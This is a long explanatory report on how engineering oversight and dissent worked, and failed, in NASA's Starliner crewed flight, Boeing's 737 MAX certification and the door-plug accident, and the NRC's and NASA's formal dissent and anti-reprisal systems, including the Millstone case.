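The 75 per cent figure depends on the starting values the researchers chose and on their decision to vary them by 30 per cent, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chances. They also assumed that an authority needs resources and prestige, so the runs could not have shown otherwise. The authority's own office helped pay for the work, although the result was hardly favourable to it. The model shows how an authority could keep its formal powers while losing its influence, and the Starliner flight is a partial example.

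### Starliner before the launch

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA decided to buy flights to the International Space Station from private companies. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts to Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion. It wanted two different spacecraft so that it could still fly crews if one was grounded. SpaceX's Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022.

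On 5 June 2024 Starliner launched with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA later appointed an independent team to investigate. The team interviewed 66 people, and its report was published in February 2026.

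*We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that the Starliner programme spent 41 months of a five-year period within six months of a scheduled launch date. When a launch is that close, every proposed test risks delaying it. The investigators, quoted in SpaceQ (2026), wrote that this constant closeness to launch "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and wore out the staff. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, gave a similar account in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), which counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and described "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

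Engineers had known since before the 2019 flight that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. Investigations of the earlier failures often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted that there was no explanation. NASA agreed to fly a crew anyway, on reasoning that Isaacman called inadequate. NASA's rules required the technical authorities' agreement, so at this stage they did not stop a decision that NASA now considers wrong.

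A technical authority can refuse a waiver only if someone knows that the spacecraft needs one. In Starliner's case, NASA's technical authorities may not have known enough to refuse. The spacecraft was supposed to be able to leave orbit after two failures in its propulsion system, and it could not. The flaw had been in the design since early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

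The contract helps explain why it took so long. NASA was buying a service, so it left most of the design to Boeing and saw less of the detail than it had with the shuttle. According to a passage quoted on the space blog Behind the Black, NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases". This resembles the tipping point in the MIT model, where risk climbs once NASA can no longer oversee its contractors.

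The blog concludes that closer supervision is the wrong remedy, because NASA has often tried to control every detail with little success. SpaceX's record partly supports this. NASA bought Dragon in the same way, and Dragons had carried 20 crews into orbit by early 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. Looser supervision therefore did not make a bad spacecraft inevitable, but it did leave NASA's engineers less able to tell that they had one.

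### The argument over bringing the crew home

Once Starliner had docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it. Managers of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing consistently said they were ready to undock, but many engineers thought this was premature. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' account, in which the technical authorities, the flight controllers' organisation and the space station programme all "felt their input was undervalued or ignored". One person recalled colleagues asking why they should bother to object when the man in charge had already chosen a direction.

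Some staff also thought that NASA was having to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal in 1986. By then NASA had a system of technical authorities with its own budgets and chains of command, but some people in the meetings still felt that the burden of proof was on them.

Several leading managers had worked on the shuttle, and some interviewees thought this had affected their judgement. A damaged shuttle usually had nowhere to wait and no other vehicle to take its crew home, so managers often had to accept the risk of landing. Starliner, however, was docked to a space station that Dragon could also reach.

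The technical authorities got more evidence only after what the investigators called "governance intervention" from above the programme. Engineers fired Starliner's thrusters in orbit and tested others at White Sands in New Mexico. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed in September, after 93 days in space, and Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025.

A thruster in Starliner's crew module failed on the way down. According to the investigators, losing the one remaining backup for that direction of control would have killed a crew. But the capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived. The state of the evidence, not the outcome, shows who was right, because NASA's engineers could not predict how the thrusters would behave. In February 2026, after another 18 months of tests, the programme's manager, Steve Stich, said they were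 still working on it.

### What the authority achieved and what it needed

The technical authorities helped to prevent a premature decision in orbit, but they had considerable advantages. Five failed thrusters were much harder to dismiss than a theoretical risk of overheating. The crew could wait on the station for months, which gave engineers time to run tests, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one evening. The policy of having two providers had made managers reluctant to give up on Starliner, but it also gave NASA another way to bring the crew home, so it could refuse to use Starliner.

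None of these advantages existed before the launch, when refusing meant further delaying a programme that was already years late and the evidence was easier to explain away. The authority gave way under those conditions, which are the more common ones.

Even with the crew in orbit, the outcome depended on senior managers. A technical authority that disagrees with a programme can withhold agreement, but only somebody above both of them can make the programme wait for more data. The authority is independent of the programme but still relies on its superiors to notice the dispute. Isaacman blamed NASA's leaders, up to then-administrator Bill Nelson, for not stepping in to refocus people on the crew's safety. The investigators wrote that discussions improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some of its people and there was general agreement that senior leaders should have been more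 active.

NASA's procedures offered a way to move the matter outside the programme sooner. A "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category, requires an independent investigation. The category includes an unexpected loss of control or damage above $2 million, and Starliner's losses were about a hundred times that amount. NASA did not declare one. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision and that the programme at first investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that a prompt declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about who had the authority to decide.

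This seems to me more a matter of design than of courage. If a loss of control had automatically moved the decision outside the programme, the doubters would not have needed to persuade anyone to intervene.

### What NASA has changed since

A week after publishing the report, NASA replaced two of the managers most closely involved. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, retired, and Stich moved to the lunar lander programme. SpacePolicyOnline noted that NASA's announcement did not connect the changes with Starliner. The new managers may listen better, but the contract is unchanged and NASA still wants a second spacecraft.

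Other changes deal more directly with what went wrong. Isaacman had already told staff to rebuild NASA's engineering skills and rely less on contractors, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). That should help the technical authorities spot problems for themselves. In June 2026 Kent Rominger, a member of the safety panel, said that the Commercial Crew Program had clarified who is responsible for what during a mission, and that a new team would make sure there was a full plan for qualifying the propulsion system before the next flight. The panel was still watching whether relations between NASA and Boeing had really improved, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

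A reorganisation in May 2026 could either strengthen or weaken NASA's engineering authority. NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer, the head of that authority. The chief engineer now has a higher rank than before, and does not manage missions directly because the mission directorates now report straight to the administrator. But the associate administrator has traditionally decided whether NASA's largest projects may move to their next stage. If Kshatriya keeps that responsibility, he will be in charge of both moving projects forward and the engineers who may object. NASA did not address this in its announcement, which described the purpose of the change as "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions".

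The pressure on Starliner remains. In February NASA admitted that its goal of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. In September it reaffirmed that goal. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) reports that NASA plans to buy six crewed missions, after cutting the number to four the previous November. The fixes and the approval of a new rocket will cost NASA about $359 million.

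NASA still has good reasons to want a second spacecraft, especially as SpaceX plans to phase out Dragon. But it now hopes to fly a crew on Starliner in 2028, and the station may retire only a few years later, so each delay will leave fewer missions to justify its cost. Isaacman said in February that he did not want "endless target launch dates". The next flight, which will not carry a crew, has since moved from April to December at the earliest.

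## Safety approval by the manufacturer's own employees: Boeing and the 737 MAX

NASA's technical authorities work outside the programme they check, but many of the engineers who approve a new American airliner on the government's behalf work for the company that builds it. Under this system, called delegated approval, the regulator lets them certify that their employer's products comply with the rules. Boeing's staff handled most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

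### Whom the approvers work for

Manufacturers cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA, the aviation regulator, has certified its design. The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Since 2005 the FAA has delegated it through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The fullest account of how the scheme worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

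Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to form a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. These employees examine designs, inspections and tests, and sign to confirm that a part or system meets the FAA's rules. They represent the FAA when they sign, but the company pays them and assigns their other work. During the MAX's development, the head of Boeing's unit was also a Boeing vice president.

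The FAA used to supervise individual designated engineers directly. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it moved to "systems oversight" of the company's unit, according to the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) by Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. By February 2021, 25 FAA engineers and project managers oversaw about 1,500 approvers at Boeing, or one for every 60.

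The FAA remains responsible for the result. It decides which tasks to delegate, reviews the approvers' work according to risk, and issues the certificate itself. It should not delegate anything new, unusual or critical to safety. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, so Boeing's share was not unusual.

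A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation explained in 2020 that a manufacturer must always *show* that its design complies, and the FAA must *find* that it does. But when the FAA delegates the finding to the manufacturer, the company both presents the evidence and judges whether it is good enough.

### What Boeing's approvers knew

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail without a command from the pilots.

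MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. Before both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS kept forcing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times on the first flight, Lion Air 610 from Jakarta, and four times in about six minutes on the second, Ethiopian Airlines 302 from Addis Ababa.

Most pilots did not know MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed learned about the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

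Some of Boeing's approvers knew about problems that the FAA did not:

| Date | What the approvers knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. | Four approvers knew of the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. |
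| 2013 | Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra cost, scrutiny and training. | An approver agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the FAA heard of it. |
| 2015 | An approver asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS wrongly. | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor. |
| 2016 | An approver questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what faulty sensor data would do. | Colleagues did not resolve the concerns, and the approver did not pass them to the FAA. |
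| 2017–18 | An approver knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose warning of a disagreement between the two sensors did not work. | The approver did not inform the FAA. |

The questions raised in 2015 and 2016 covered much of what later went wrong on the two flights. The approvers had the expertise that delegation is supposed to provide, and some used it. But they took their doubts to colleagues at Boeing who were working to finish the aircraft, and in several cases no rule required them to tell the FAA.

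### What the programme was trying to avoid

The MAX, which Boeing developed to compete with the Airbus A320neo, sold faster than any previous Boeing aircraft. An important selling point was that pilots who already flew the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. The programme had a standing directive to keep the training at "Level B", which did not include a simulator. Any new feature that pilots had to learn about put that goal at risk.

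This directive affected a safety feature called synthetic airspeed. An airliner normally calculates its speed from air pressure measured at its nose. A synthetic system estimates the speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle-of-attack sensors, so pilots still have a figure if the normal instruments fail. Because it uses the angle-of-attack sensors, it can also help reveal when one is faulty. Boeing had already installed such a system on its 787.

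In February 2013 one of Boeing's technical pilots warned in an email that making synthetic airspeed standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise the Level B directive. A year later an internal Boeing paper recommended adding it to the 737 at the next suitable software update, but Boeing did not do so. According to press reports, a Boeing engineer complained internally that colleagues had proposed the system three times and managers had rejected it over cost and training. He later told the Senate that his manager had said in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

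Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee's staff that he had not heard of the proposal until the press reported it. He said that Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them. The 2013 email confirms that training was a concern, while the evidence about cost comes mainly from the engineer. The proposed system might have helped the Lion Air pilots identify the faulty sensor, but the Ethiopian pilots diagnosed the problem without it and still lost control.

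The FAA also took Boeing's costs into account. New airliners have had a modern cockpit system for ranking warnings since 1982, but the FAA let Boeing leave it off the MAX after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The pilots on both flights faced several confusing alerts at once.

Boeing's managers put clocks in the programme's main conference room, counting down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Leverkuhn called them an "excitement generator", but also said "the value of a day" was a mantra of the programme. Most large projects have deadlines, so the clocks prove little by themselves. The clearest evidence that cost and schedule mattered is what Boeing gave up for them. In 2012, for instance, it saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the planned retesting of the MAX's electronics.

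### A warning from the factory

Ed Pierson, a retired Navy captain, was a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, where workers assembled the MAX. In June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, to say that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the building. He wrote that workers were exhausted and, under schedule pressure, were bypassing established procedures, deliberately or not. He recommended stopping the production line until the workers caught up.

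Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that he was trying to make sure people took time off. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing was then increasing production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Pierson took early retirement in August. In early September the Seattle Times reported that the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule, up from 26,600 a week earlier.

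After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, its lawyers and, in February 2019, every member of its board. A company lawyer talked to him, but he says no board member replied. A second MAX crashed less than three weeks after his letter to the board. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, later told Congress that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and added quality checks, but acknowledged that it had not slowed production.

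The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the faults Pierson described contributed to either crash. The defective sensor on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part that a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before the crash. But an accident in 2024 involved the same factory and the kind of mistake he feared.

### The 2016 survey

In November 2016, while the FAA was finishing its work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA unit, and more than 520 people took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Of the approvers who answered, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who had felt pressure had felt it more than once. In their comments they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion between their two roles.

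Muilenburg correctly told Congress that 97 per cent of those surveyed knew how to report pressure, but nearly a third of them expected trouble if they reported it. John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer, said that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat approvers, and that the FAA had audited its response to the survey and agreed with it.

People with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. But even if nobody who skipped the survey had ever felt pressure, about 200 people had, or one in seven if the unit had about 1,500 members in 2016, as it did in 2021. The survey does not show how often pressure changed what an approver signed.

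Similar pressure existed outside Boeing. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf and also prepare the same engines to pass those tests.

### Who disputes the committee's account

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the rules, and a draft FAA review in February 2019 reached the same conclusion about MCAS. The committee's staff replied that if an aircraft type can meet every rule and still crash twice, the rules are flawed. Muilenburg acknowledged Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but said this pressure "never takes priority over safety".

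The committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, objected that the report was partisan and said that Congress should base any changes on experts' recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation's committee had already judged the certification system effective. The system's supporters could point out that only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers did most of the certification work.

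That record is good evidence that delegation does not make flying dangerous in general, but weaker evidence about any one new design, because a serious fault can remain hidden until a particular sensor fails. The committee's staff thought the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

Democrats and Republicans agreed on more than their statements suggest. At a hearing in December 2019, members of both parties criticised the FAA for responding slowly to Pierson, and a year later they passed a reform law together.

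### The 2020 law and Boeing's reorganisation

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over it. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's ODA unit, instead of leaving the choice to the company, and must assign its own safety advisers to supervise and talk to them. The agency may not delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

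The act also made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with the approvers' work. Interference includes harassment, threats and giving approvers other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The last provision addresses the problem Kucera described, in which the job itself places conflicting demands on an approver even if nobody makes threats.

The FAA was slow to carry out the act and missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. By the end of that year, it was again investigating undue pressure in Boeing's unit.

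Boeing meanwhile appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, had its engineers report to the chief engineer, and changed how it managed the approvers. The act required a panel of outside and industry experts to assess the results. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the panel's 24 members reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducted over 250 interviews before publishing their findings in February 2024.

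The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through an approver's salary or place on the furlough (temporary lay-off) list. Some approvers said that their managers' behaviour or their own assignments had changed after they raised concerns. The panel also worried that Boeing was not training enough new approvers or keeping the ones it had.

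These findings carry particular weight because the panel included people from Boeing, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers, and had done most of its work before the accident in January 2024. However, they rely heavily on employee interviews, and some employees treated the panel as an audit. Boeing said it had taken important steps but had more work to do.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted them all that September in a short statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). It had already given Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its problems, instead of the six months the panel proposed.

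### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX soon after it took off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the opening for an emergency exit that an airline does not need. The pilots landed safely and nobody died.

The National Transportation Safety Board's 2025 accident report found that the four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby, but nobody made the required record, so nobody knew to check whether the bolts had been put back. The Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the FAA for not dealing effectively with Boeing's repeated failures to document such work.

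Unlike MCAS, this was a failure of assembly rather than design, and the approvers had no part in removing the bolts. But after the accident, the FAA examined how Boeing built and delivered aircraft, and found that an approver had also come under schedule pressure.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found hundreds of breaches of the quality rules at Boeing's Renton factory and at the Kansas factory of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had also asked the agency to approve two aircraft that were not fit to fly. After an approver determined that a 737 MAX did not meet the required standards, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the approver to sign for it anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The agency did not disclose whether the approver signed.

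This happened nearly three years after Congress banned interference, and after Boeing had reorganised the unit. It is only one case, and the new rules may have helped bring it to light. But it confirms the panel's finding that the reforms had left room for interference.

The FAA proposed the largest fines the law allowed, but together they came to about a quarter of Boeing's profit on one MAX, which the credit-rating agency Moody's has estimated at $12 million to $15 million. Earlier penalties had not solved the problem either. A 2015 settlement cost Boeing $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms, and required the two most senior people in its ODA unit to stop advocating for the company.

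### Delegation or direct inspection

Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer at MIT who served on the expert panel, lost his sister in one of the MAX crashes, but he still expects some form of delegation to last forever. He argued at a Senate hearing, reproduced in Cantwell's *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2024), that the world's experts on a new aircraft work for its manufacturer and the FAA cannot match them. He said the FAA needs people who can understand those experts and work out what their designs mean for safety.

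If each of Boeing's 1,500 approvers spent only one day a week on approvals, the FAA would need 300 full-time engineers to replace them, 12 times as many as it had overseeing Boeing in 2021. It would have to recruit many of these engineers from the companies it regulates.

Government employees can be swayed by pressure too. The House committee's staff described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about rudder cables on the MAX. Before the 787 entered service, an FAA engineer warned that its lithium-ion batteries needed a fireproof enclosure, but managers did not require one. Two batteries caught fire in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing enclosed them. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56 per cent said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

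Direct inspection has a clear advantage where the work is easy to check. An inspector does not need to be a leading expert to see that four bolts are missing or that a record does not exist, and the manufacturer cannot cut the inspector's salary. De Luis called putting more FAA staff in factories an "excellent idea". More inspectors would do less to catch a flaw like the one in MCAS, which depended on how software, a sensor and surprised pilots would interact. To catch that flaw, the FAA needed to hear what Boeing's own specialists already suspected.

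De Luis therefore put most weight on visibility. He thought that if enough people had seen the MCAS design, somebody would have objected that a single failed sensor could bring down the aircraft. The panel recommended a programme, already used by many airlines, that sends workers' safety reports to the FAA and the union as well as to management, and protects the workers from punishment. A rule that approvers must pass unresolved safety concerns to the FAA would serve the same purpose and need far fewer inspectors than ending delegation, but approvers would still have to risk annoying the managers who decide their pay. The panel's witnesses described a "very real fear of retribution" among Boeing staff who held their ground.

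The FAA has combined the two approaches for airworthiness certificates, which each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped letting Boeing issue these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, less than three weeks after proposing the fines, it let Boeing resume for some aircraft, with the company and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's approvers on the same production lines, although Boeing knows in advance whose week it is.

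## Formal dissent and protection from reprisal in nuclear power and at NASA

Boeing's approvers asked good questions about MCAS, but nobody outside the programme had to answer them. Formal dissent procedures try to prevent this by letting an engineer record a disagreement that a named, more senior person must answer. The NRC and NASA both have them, and American nuclear plants run related programmes for reporting faults and concerns. Few people will use any of these if they expect to be punished for it, so the law also protects nuclear workers from dismissal, harassment and other reprisals for raising a concern.

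| Procedure | Who can use it | Who answers | Time allowed | Publication | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Staff who helped write or review a draft | The manager who signs the document | 11–15 business days since March 2026 (about 59 before) | Possible if the dissenter asks | File a differing professional opinion |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Any employee or contractor | An office director or regional administrator | 11–21 business days since March 2026 (135 before) | Possible if the dissenter asks | Employees can appeal to the NRC's top manager or, for some offices, its commissioners |
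| NASA formal dissent | Anyone working on a programme | Managers one level up | No fixed limit | Stays in the programme's records | Appeal as far as NASA's administrator |
| Nuclear plant's corrective action programme | Anyone at the plant | The plant's managers | Depends on the seriousness of the fault | None, but NRC inspectors can read the reports | Go to the employee concerns programme or the NRC |
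| Nuclear plant's employee concerns programme | Anyone at the plant | A company office outside the worker's chain of command | The company decides | None | Go to the NRC |

### Disagreeing inside the NRC

Before the NRC issues a document such as a licence approval, the staff who worked on it normally sign to show that they agree. The NRC (2006) introduced the non-concurrence process so that any of them could refuse and explain why in writing. The manager responsible for the document must consider the objection, but Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review for the NRC, noted that the manager could sign first for a "compelling reason". Unlike a refusal by NASA's technical authority, which blocks a waiver, a non-concurrence only obliges a manager to respond.

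Once the NRC has settled its position, a dissenter has to file a differing professional opinion (DPO), following steps set out in a directive (NRC, 2023). The dissenter fills in a form that explains what is wrong with the agency's position and what could happen if it does not change. A programme manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to settle it informally. If that fails, the NRC sets up a panel, normally of three experts, one from a list the dissenter supplies. Panel members must not have authority over the dissenter and, where possible, should not have helped form the disputed position.

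Under the 2023 directive, the panel had 75 business days to report, and the office director had another 30 to decide. The director did not have to follow the panel's advice. A dissenter who lost could appeal within 15 business days, and the target for answering an appeal was 77 business days. A case that went through appeal could take about ten months even if everyone met their targets.

Dissenters can work on their case during office hours. The process does not accept anonymous submissions, but dissenters can stay unnamed by asking a manager to file for them. They must still carry out work that follows from the decision they oppose. When a case closes, the dissenter can ask for the file to be made public, and managers decide how much to release.

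### A dissent over a broken generator

In December 2016 an emergency diesel generator broke apart during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. Each reactor there has two of these generators, which power the cooling systems if outside power fails. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one out of action. The owner asked the NRC for up to 21 days, and then for up to 62, to make repairs without shutting down the reactor. The NRC approved both requests.

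Troy Pruett, a senior manager in the NRC's regional office, filed a DPO against the approvals. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the NRC put one of Pruett's nominees on the review panel and chose the other three members itself. The panel reported on 5 June 2017 with 18 observations about how the agency had handled the requests. One was that owners rarely split a request in two like this, and that reviewers would need guidance if it became common. But most of the panel sided with the NRC's managers, and the decision on 28 June was also in the managers' favour. The NRC published the file on 21 July.

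The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, thought the choice of panel had made the result predictable. A dissenter's nominee is always in a minority, but that does not show that the other members were biased. The timing is a more serious problem, because the 62-day permission had expired months before the panel reported. Even if the panel had agreed with Pruett completely, its decision could only have affected future cases.

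Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used every stage of the NRC's system for formal dissent. He believed that the plant had not shown, as its licence required, that it could withstand an earthquake on a newly discovered fault nearby. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion (DPO) in July 2013, and the reactors kept running while the NRC considered his objections. The NRC rejected the DPO in May 2014 and his appeal that September because it judged that earlier earthquake studies already covered the danger.

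DPOs are rare. The NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004, or two or three a year in an agency that then had nearly 4,000 staff. It had decided 24 of them, and one dissenter had withdrawn. The figures do not include how many DPOs changed a decision. Harrison checked staff complaints against the NRC's tracking systems and confirmed that cases were slow, but the data could not be used to test the other complaints.

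Senior NRC staff told Harrison that they would keep both procedures even if a dissent never changed anything, because staff deserved a formal hearing. Harrison warned against measuring success by the number of cases, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. For example, there may be no case to count when a manager takes an objection seriously early on. But without a record of results, an engineer deciding whether to file cannot tell whether it is worth the trouble.

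### Dissent at NASA and in nuclear plants

Under NASA's rules, members of a project team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it anyway, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on and the case for each position. They present it together to managers one level up, in both the programme and the technical authority. The dissenter can keep appealing until the dispute reaches NASA's administrator. If time is short, they can argue the case in person and write it up later.

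In a prominent dissent before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded their opposition to launching because foam could still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that a damaged shuttle's crew could wait on the space station for rescue, and that a long delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision, and the shuttle returned safely.

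The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, any more than Starliner's did, and he was partly trading one schedule problem for another. But the dissent served its purpose in 2006, because Griffin heard the objection, answered it and took responsibility for the decision. In 1986 the argument over the O-rings never reached the person in charge of the launch. The procedure does less for people who think their managers have already decided, as some of the Starliner staff did. Harrison's review reports that NASA measured its dissent process only through questions in safety culture surveys, which cannot show how often a dissent changed a decision.

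Nuclear plants rely on two other channels. The NRC's quality rules require every plant to have a corrective action programme for finding and fixing faults. Anyone can report a problem, from a leaking valve to a misleading procedure, and managers rank the reports by seriousness. For serious faults, they must find the cause and prevent a repeat. A worker who does not trust managers to do this can go to the employee concerns programme, whose investigators work outside the normal chain of command and keep names confidential. The NRC does not require this programme, but most plants have one. A worker can also take an allegation straight to the NRC.

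### What the law gives a worker who suffers reprisal

An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids reactor owners and their contractors to discriminate against employees for protected activities. These include reporting a possible safety violation to the employer or the NRC, refusing to take part in an illegal practice after pointing it out, and testifying to Congress. The ban covers dismissal, pay and other conditions of employment. Companies also cannot use a settlement to stop a worker from giving information to the NRC. If a company breaks the rule, the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence, but cannot reinstate the worker.

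A nuclear worker punished for protected activity, such as raising a safety concern, has to seek a remedy from the Department of Labor under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The worker must file a complaint within 180 days of the reprisal and show that the protected activity contributed to it. The employer then loses unless it can prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. The department can order the company to reinstate the worker with back pay, compensation and legal costs. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, the worker can go to federal court.

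Section 211 places the heavier burden of proof on the employer, which makes sense because the employer holds the personnel files. But the law provides a remedy only after the harm is done, and a manager can hold back a career in many ways that are hard to prove. Colleagues who saw the retaliation may keep quiet about their own concerns long before a court rules. The NRC's directive calls this a chilling effect, which it defines as a reasonable perception that managers are suppressing or discouraging concerns, or will punish people who raise them. By this definition, a plant can have a chilling effect even if nobody has broken the law.

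In a 1996 policy statement, the NRC told companies that, as well as refraining from reprisal, they should maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly, give them proper priority and report back to the employees. This is an expectation, not a rule, so the NRC cannot fine a company simply because its staff are afraid to raise concerns. When it finds widespread fear, it can describe the problem in a public "chilled work environment letter" and ask what the company will do about it.

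### Millstone and Watts Bar

The 1996 policy came out while the NRC was dealing with Millstone, a plant in Connecticut where Northeast Utilities owned three reactors. To refuel the oldest one, crews moved hot fuel into a pool of water. They were supposed to wait at least 250 hours after shutdown, but George Galatis, a senior engineer, discovered in the early 1990s that they sometimes began after as little as 65. Starting early shortened the shutdown, which saved the company money on replacement electricity, but the hotter fuel could have overwhelmed the pool's cooling system if part of it failed.

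*Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. It reported that he had pressed his managers for 18 months before going to the NRC, and that the agency's staff had known about the practice for years. The NRC had fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 in 1993 over its treatment of another engineer, Paul Blanch. By the spring of 1996 all three Millstone reactors were shut. An NRC review team examined past cases at the plant, interviewed the people involved, and concluded that its managers did not tolerate dissent.

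In October 1996 the NRC ordered Millstone's owner to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent organisation to oversee it. The consultants interviewed staff, checked how managers treated complaints and reported to both the NRC and the company. The commissioners also decided that no Millstone reactor could restart without their vote. Workers' concerns normally threaten production, but here the company could not resume production until workers felt able to raise them. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did.

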